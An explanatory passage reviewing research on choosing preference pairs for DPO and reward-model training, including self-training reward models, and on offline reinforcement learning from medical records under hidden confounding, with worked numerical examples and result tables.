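In this setting, Xiao and colleagues found that best-worst pairs stop helping as the pool grows. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, on pairs picked by an existing reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

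To find better pairs, the researchers treated the rewards for each prompt as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked seven responses: the best, the worst and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. They then trained four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 policies. The best results usually came from rejecting the response near $\mu-2\sigma$. With 400 samples and the best response as the preferred one, rejecting that response raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%.

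The rejected response's exact position mattered less than avoiding the very worst response. Rejecting a response near $\mu-\sigma$ gave 48.3%, and rejecting an average one gave 48.2%. Performance fell sharply only when the two responses were too similar. For example, pairing the best response with one near $\mu+2\sigma$ gave 28.4%. Xiao and colleagues finally recommend preferring the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They call the latter a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although the worst of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean.

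Their explanation is that the reward gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Once the gap is large, the loss is close to its minimum and the pair provides little further training signal. Best-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the pairs they compared but not the best policies, which suggests overfitting.

None of this directly refutes West-of-N, because DPO trains the policy itself, while West-of-N trains a reward model. If the policy almost never generates a certain bizarre response, making that response even less likely won't improve the ordinary ones. A reward model only scores responses, so it may benefit from examples of terrible ones. West-of-N also mixes its pairs with an equal number of human ones, many of which compare responses of similar quality.

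The experiments suggest that the two settings differ. Under DPO, replacing the worst response with an average one helped a lot, but when Pace and colleagues replaced the worst response with a random one, the reward model did worse on every measure. Still, reward models train on a loss of the same form, so overly easy pairs could waste their training too. Pace and colleagues did not test a moderately bad rejected response. At N = 64, using one might make little difference, because the worst of 64 normally distributed scores is about $2.3\sigma$ below the mean, not far from the position that Xiao and colleagues favour.

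### RMBoost's comparison

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested West-of-N as a baseline for their own method. Their method has a language model write a response, then instructs it to write a better or worse version by changing listed qualities, such as accuracy and coverage for a summary. The label comes from the instruction, as in RLCD, but the second response is an edit of the first. A judge model then checks each pair, and this step removed about a quarter of them.

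The researchers tested four small reward models on three datasets (UltraFeedback, the Reddit summaries and a set of long answers to questions), for 12 comparisons. When they mixed synthetic pairs with the original preference data, RMBoost beat the original data alone in all 12. West-of-N did so in only four, once by 0.01 points. West-of-N beat RLAIF in 11 of the 12 but lost to RLCD in every one. On the Reddit data with Gemma 2B, for example, accuracy was 70.7% both with the original data alone and with West-of-N added, and 71.5% with either RLCD or RMBoost added.

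This reverses the order that Pace and colleagues found for West-of-N and RLCD. A difference in set-up probably hurt West-of-N. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, generated the synthetic data for every method, so the pairs were not on-policy and West-of-N lost one of its two intended advantages. A large model also follows detailed instructions well, which helps methods that ask it for a good or bad response.

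Shen and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on stored comparisons, which can miss improvements on a policy's own responses. They also had the reward models pick the best of nine responses from a fine-tuned policy, and a larger model trained on the original preferences judged the picks. RMBoost won between 60% and 80% of the comparisons with each rival method, so its advantage extended beyond the stored data. The study is evidence against using West-of-N with responses from another model when that model can write good and bad responses on request, though it is not a replication of West-of-N as Pace and colleagues designed it.

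### Self-training for reward models that reason

More recent work applies self-training to generative reward models, which write an assessment of two responses before choosing one. Preference datasets rarely include such assessments, which cost more to collect from people than simple choices between responses.

In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to explain a given preference, using about 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback. They used this model to add explanations to a million labelled pairs and trained a reward model on the result. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with half a million unlabelled pairs. In each round, the reward model chose the better response in each pair, the first model explained the choice, and the reward model was trained on the choices and explanations.

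Wang and colleagues describe GRAM-R² as the first use of self-training for reward models, but West-of-N had already done it in January 2024. To reduce wrong labels, West-of-N searches a pool of responses for an easy pair. GRAM-R² instead takes the pairs it is given, has the reward model judge each one several times, and keeps the majority verdict if the model's confidence is high enough. Rule-based checks also remove badly formed explanations.

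With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content. A conventional reward model trained on the same labelled data scored 76.0%, and a generative one without the added explanations scored 79.2%. Those gaps combine the effects of reasoning, human-written explanations and unlabelled data, so self-training accounts for only part of them. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added data, with the largest gains up to 1.5 million examples. Pace and colleagues had found that ordinary self-training made their reward models worse, so GRAM-R²'s filtering, explanations and scale may together make up for not choosing extreme pairs.

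*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without a separate teacher. The model judges each pair of responses eight times, and each vote counts as −1 for the first response or +1 for the second. The method adds the average vote to the average label the model gave that pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. If the current votes average −0.2 and the earlier labels average 0.5, the total is 0.3 and the new label favors the second response. Reinforcement learning then rewards judgments that match the label, with a small bonus for explanations that resemble the model's other explanations of the same pair.

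This method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, from 70.9% to 73.5% across five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%. Without the record of earlier labels, the average was 70.4%, slightly lower than before this training, so a model that learns only from its own current votes can get worse.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to help choose their training data, although they say that the method needs no human annotations. They removed every pair on which the model's eight answers all matched the human label, leaving about 12,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The model never trained on the labels, but a developer with only unlabelled pairs could not have selected the same examples.

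## Pace's work on learning decisions from recorded data

Pace's medical work on policies and rewards assumes that a learning system cannot experiment on patients and has to learn from existing records. Hospital records include what doctors observed, what they did and what happened to the patient, but not what would have happened under a different treatment.

Imitation learning trains a policy to make the same choices as the doctors. It needs no measure of success, but it also copies the doctors' mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded outcomes to try to find a policy that would do better than the doctors. This requires estimating the value of actions that doctors rarely took, for which there is the least data. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate will often take an overestimated one, much as Best-of-N sampling can pick an overrated response.

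The usual remedy is pessimism, which means preferring actions whose predicted value is still high after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts 80% survival with treatment A, give or take 20 points, and 75% with treatment B, give or take 5. A pessimistic policy compares the low ends of these ranges, 60% and 70%, and chooses B.

Checking a learned policy is also hard, because researchers usually have to estimate its success from the same kind of records. In a study that ETH Zurich lists among Pace's publications, Drudi, Fechner and colleagues (2024) learned a treatment policy for heart failure in intensive care and estimated that it would cut mortality by about 20%. They caution that they had no external validation and that their evaluation method has limitations.

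### POETREE: describing how doctors decide

In *POETREE* ("Policy Extraction through Decision Trees"), Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) used imitation learning to describe doctors' decisions as decision trees that other doctors can read. Many clinical guidelines are already decision trees, so clinicians are familiar with the format.

An ordinary decision tree sends each patient either left or right at every branch. POETREE uses soft branches, which send the patient both ways with different probabilities. If $x$ is the list of observations about a patient, the probability of going right at branch $n$ is

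$$p_n(x) = \sigma(w_n \cdot x + b_n),$$

where training sets the weights $w_n$ and the offset $b_n$. A patient with a 0.8 probability of going right at the first branch and 0.7 at the second reaches the leaf at the end of that path with probability 0.56. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible actions, such as 90% for ordering a scan and 10% for not ordering one. POETREE takes its prediction from the leaf that the patient is most likely to reach.

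Soft branches make the tree differentiable, so gradient descent can train all the branches together. The loss compares each leaf's action probabilities with the doctor's action, and counts each leaf in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Every patient therefore contributes to every branch, which helps when there are only a few thousand patients.

The tree also grows during training. The algorithm starts with a small tree, splits one leaf into a branch with two leaves, and trains that branch. It keeps the split if predictions on validation data improve and otherwise restores the leaf. When no split helps, it retrains the whole tree and removes branches that patients rarely reach. On the dementia data described below, the grown trees had about 40% fewer parameters than fixed trees of the same depth.

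Doctors also take a patient's past into account. Each leaf of the tree therefore produces a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's history, which becomes an input at the next visit. The leaf also predicts what the doctor will observe at that visit. For a given patient the history is already known, so its effect on each branch is a constant, which POETREE adds to the offset $b_n$. The displayed tree tests only today's observations, with thresholds that depend on the past. In a tree for prescribing antibiotics, for example, the temperature threshold depended on whether the patient's history suggested an infection.

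Pace and her co-authors tested the method on three datasets. The first covers 1,625 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, and the task is to predict whether the doctor orders a brain scan at each visit. The second covers 4,222 intensive care patients from the MIMIC-III database, and the task is to predict antibiotic prescriptions from eight measurements. The third contains 1,000 simulated patients, whose doctor follows a known rule of treating anyone who has tested positive at the current visit or either of the previous two.

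The table compares POETREE with a decision tree that ignores history, a recurrent neural network, and INTERPOLE, an earlier interpretable method that maps estimates of a patient's disease state to actions. The last three columns give the probability that a method ranks a random case where the doctor acted above a random case where the doctor did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Clarity, rated by clinicians (out of 10) | Brain scans | Antibiotics | Simulated patients |
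|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | not reported |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

POETREE predicted about as well as the neural network and was far easier to read, though only five clinicians gave ratings. Its lead over the network on the brain scans was within the margin of error, and the network's antibiotic probabilities were slightly better calibrated. Each branch of the trained tree weighs several observations at once, but the readable version keeps only the most important one, which lowered the score on the brain scans from 0.62 to 0.59.

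In the dementia data, the tree shows that doctors seldom rescan healthy people, repeatedly scan people whose symptoms are getting worse, and stop once the diagnosis is clear, which agrees with published guidelines. INTERPOLE could not represent that last step. The tree can also flag unusual decisions. At 8.4% of visits, it gave at least a 90% probability to a scan that the doctor did not order. Pace and colleagues suggest that some of these are mistakes, and estimate that 6.7% of patients had their scan late.

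That reading needs caution because a score of 0.62 means the tree leaves out much of what determines whether a doctor orders a scan. A doctor who departs from the tree may have had a good reason that nobody recorded. The surveyed clinicians also pointed out that the numbers summarising a patient's history are hard to interpret.

### Hidden confounding

Unrecorded reasons for doctors' decisions do more harm when the aim is to improve on those decisions. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 look grey and breathless, which the doctors notice but nobody records. A drug raises survival from 40% to 50% among these sicker patients and from 80% to 90% among the others. The doctors give it to 90 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others.

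Of the 100 treated patients, 54 survive (45 of the sicker ones and 9 of the others). Of the 100 untreated patients, 76 survive (4 of the sicker ones and 72 of the others). The drug therefore appears to lower survival by 22 percentage points, but 70% of all patients would survive if everyone received it, compared with 60% if no one did. The patients' appearance is a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the data that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

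More records of the same kind would not show whether the drug helps or harms patients, because they fit both a world in which the drug helps and doctors give it to sicker patients, and a world in which all the patients are alike and the drug is harmful. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) measure how much the value of an action varies across worlds that fit the data equally well, without trying to work out which world is real. They call this variation delphic uncertainty, after the ambiguous oracle at Delphi.

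It differs from the two kinds of uncertainty that researchers usually measure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, since two identical patients can respond differently to the same drug. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and shrinks as more arrives. If $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $w$ a world that fits the data and $\theta$ the parameters of a model of that world, the total variance splits into three parts:

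$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w,\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w])\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{delphic}}.$$

With unlimited data and no chance involved, the first two parts vanish and the third remains.

Nobody can list every possible world, so the method trains models of a sample of them, 10 in the sepsis experiment below and 15 in the experiment on hospital records. Each model infers a hidden variable from a patient's record and uses it to predict the doctor's actions and the outcome. The models differ in how many dimensions this variable has and how widely it can vary. The delphic uncertainty $u_d$ is the variance of the models' value estimates.

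The penalty enters at the point where offline reinforcement learning updates its estimates. The algorithm normally moves the value of action $a$ in state $s$ towards the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Delphic offline reinforcement learning uses a lower target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\,u_d(s,a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Pace and colleagues add this penalty to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which already makes pessimistic value estimates for actions with little data.

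In the drug example, survival is 54% in one world and 70% in the other if everyone gets the drug, and 76% and 60% if nobody does. The variance is 64 for both options, so the penalty doesn't help choose between them. It does help when there is a third option with less confounding. Suppose doctors give a second drug regardless of how patients look, and 65% survive in both worlds. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the penalised values are 38 for the first drug, 60 for no drug and 65 for the second drug. The second drug is not the best choice in either world, but its worst case is better than that of the other two options.

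### Tests on sepsis and hospital records

The first test used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated doctor could use patients' diabetes status to choose treatments, but the learning algorithms had no access to it. In the simulator, diabetes changes the effect of only one treatment, vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Delphic uncertainty was highest for that treatment. The uncertainty grew as the doctor's choices depended more on diabetes, and it did not shrink with more data.

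With strong confounding, the learned policy scored 54.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Imitating the doctor scored 38.5, and CQL, an ordinary offline reinforcement learning method, did worse at 31.1. A policy that could experiment in the simulator scored 67.8. When the researchers changed the penalty to rule out every action above an uncertainty threshold, the learned policy's score fell to 24.6, below CQL's.

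The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays at Bern University Hospital. The task was to decide when to give fluids and vasopressors to avoid circulatory failure. True confounders are missing from such records, so the researchers created artificial ones by deleting up to 14 variables before training. They then used the deleted variables to estimate how well each policy would do. In the table, confounding strength is the largest ratio by which a deleted variable changes the probability that doctors choose a treatment. A value of 1 means no effect.

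| Deleted variables | Confounding strength | Imitation | CQL | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when confounding was strong and made little difference when it was weak. The gains are much smaller than in the simulator, at 2 to 4 points over the better alternative in the first three rows.

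Six clinicians also compared treatment choices for 45 artificial patients without knowing which method had made them. They preferred the delphic policy's choices to those of imitation when confounding was strong, but preferred imitation when they had more information about the patient. The researchers had picked cases where the methods disagreed, so the comparison does not show how often the difference would matter in practice.

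The main weakness is that the trained models may all miss the true explanation. Their predictions can then agree and still be wrong, which makes the penalty too small. Pace and colleagues leave open how best to choose the models. Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. They tried four values and kept the policy with the best estimated results, but a confounder missing from the records can bias that estimate too. Training many models also takes a lot of computation. All the tests were medical.

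### Sim-OPRL: choosing what to ask an expert

POETREE needs no measure of success, but the delphic method requires a predefined one. If nobody has defined a measure, experts can compare possible courses of treatment, and a reward model can learn from their choices. In an existing method, from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), people compare segments of recorded histories. They can therefore compare only treatments that doctors have already given, which may not include the best one.

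Sim-OPRL, the simulation method that Pace and colleagues proposed in 2024, generates new histories for the expert to compare. It works as follows:

1. Train several models on the records to predict how a patient's state changes after each action.
2. Train several reward models on the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that would be best if that model were right.
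4. Simulate patients under these policies, and pick the two histories whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
5. Ask the expert which is better, and repeat from step 2.

The method is optimistic about rewards when it chooses questions, because it considers any policy that might turn out to be the best. If a policy looks good only because of a mistake in a reward model, the expert's answer helps to correct the mistake, at the cost of one question. The final policy gets no such correction, and its mistakes would fall on patients. Sim-OPRL therefore chooses it pessimistically, by maximising the expected total of

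$$\hat R - \big(\lambda_R u_R + \lambda_T u_T\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward, $u_R$ is the uncertainty about it, and $u_T$ is the uncertainty about how the patient's state will change. The method is pessimistic about $u_T$ even when choosing questions, since an expert's opinion of a history that the model cannot predict reliably is of little use. In a small test problem, performance fell when the researchers removed this pessimism from either stage.

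Pace and her colleagues measured how many comparisons each method needed to learn a policy that scored within 20 points of the best possible one on a 100-point scale. In the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed 225, while a method that picks the most uncertain pairs of recorded histories needed 642. Sim-OPRL also needed fewer than that method in four other environments. With a simulated running robot, for example, it needed 50 and the other method needed 71. A method that could experiment in the sepsis simulator needed 75 comparisons there.

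Better records also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the researchers' analysis, this number grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall that the user will accept and $\epsilon_T$ is the part caused by errors in predicting patients. If the user accepts a shortfall of 20 points and those errors account for 10, eliminating the errors would cut the number of comparisons to a quarter.

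The answers in these experiments came from the simulator's true reward function rather than from experts, so the results do not show how well clinicians can judge simulated patients or whether they would answer 225 such questions.

Sim-OPRL picks the pair whose label is hardest to predict, because an expert will label it and the least predictable answer is the most informative. West-of-N does the opposite and picks the pair whose label is easiest to predict, because the label comes from the teacher model itself.

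### Uncertain pairs in direct preference optimization

Pace also helped apply pessimism to language models. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, addresses the problem that DPO treats all preference pairs as equally reliable. As with reward models, a pair has the most influence when the policy ranks its two responses in the opposite order from the label, which often happens when the label is wrong. The paper proposes keeping doubtful pairs in the data but limiting how much the policy learns from them.

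The researchers trained five reward models on different parts of the data and used the spread of their scores as the uncertainty $u$ of each response. The simplest penalty depends on the difference between the two responses' uncertainties, so it disappears when both are equally uncertain. The version that worked best avoids this by scaling each response separately:

$$-\log\sigma\big(e^{u_+/\tau}\,\hat r_+ - e^{u_-/\tau}\,\hat r_-\big).$$

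Here $\hat r$ is the score that DPO implicitly gives a response, and $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty.

The formula weakens training only on some uncertain pairs. In the best setting, the average scaling factor was 1.3. If both responses have that factor and the policy already favours the preferred response by 2 points, the strength of the pair's effect on training falls from 0.12 to 0.09. If the policy favours the other response by 2 points, the strength rises from 0.88 to 1.21. The penalty therefore stops the policy from learning an uncertain pair too thoroughly, but it offers little protection against a wrong label that the policy has not yet learned.

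Houliston and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 Medium, a very small language model with 355 million parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data. On 500 test prompts, the average reward score was −0.026 before preference training, −0.001 after ordinary DPO and 0.099 with the best penalty. The human-preferred responses in the data scored 0.306. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain pairs, the score was −0.271 after ordinary DPO and −0.083 with the same penalty.

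The same reward models produced these scores and the uncertainty estimates, and they agreed with held-out human choices only 67% of the time. Ordinary DPO barely improved on the starting model, so some of the gain may come from stronger updates early in training, although the researchers had tuned DPO's settings beforehand. They describe the experiments as illustrative and call for tests on more powerful models.
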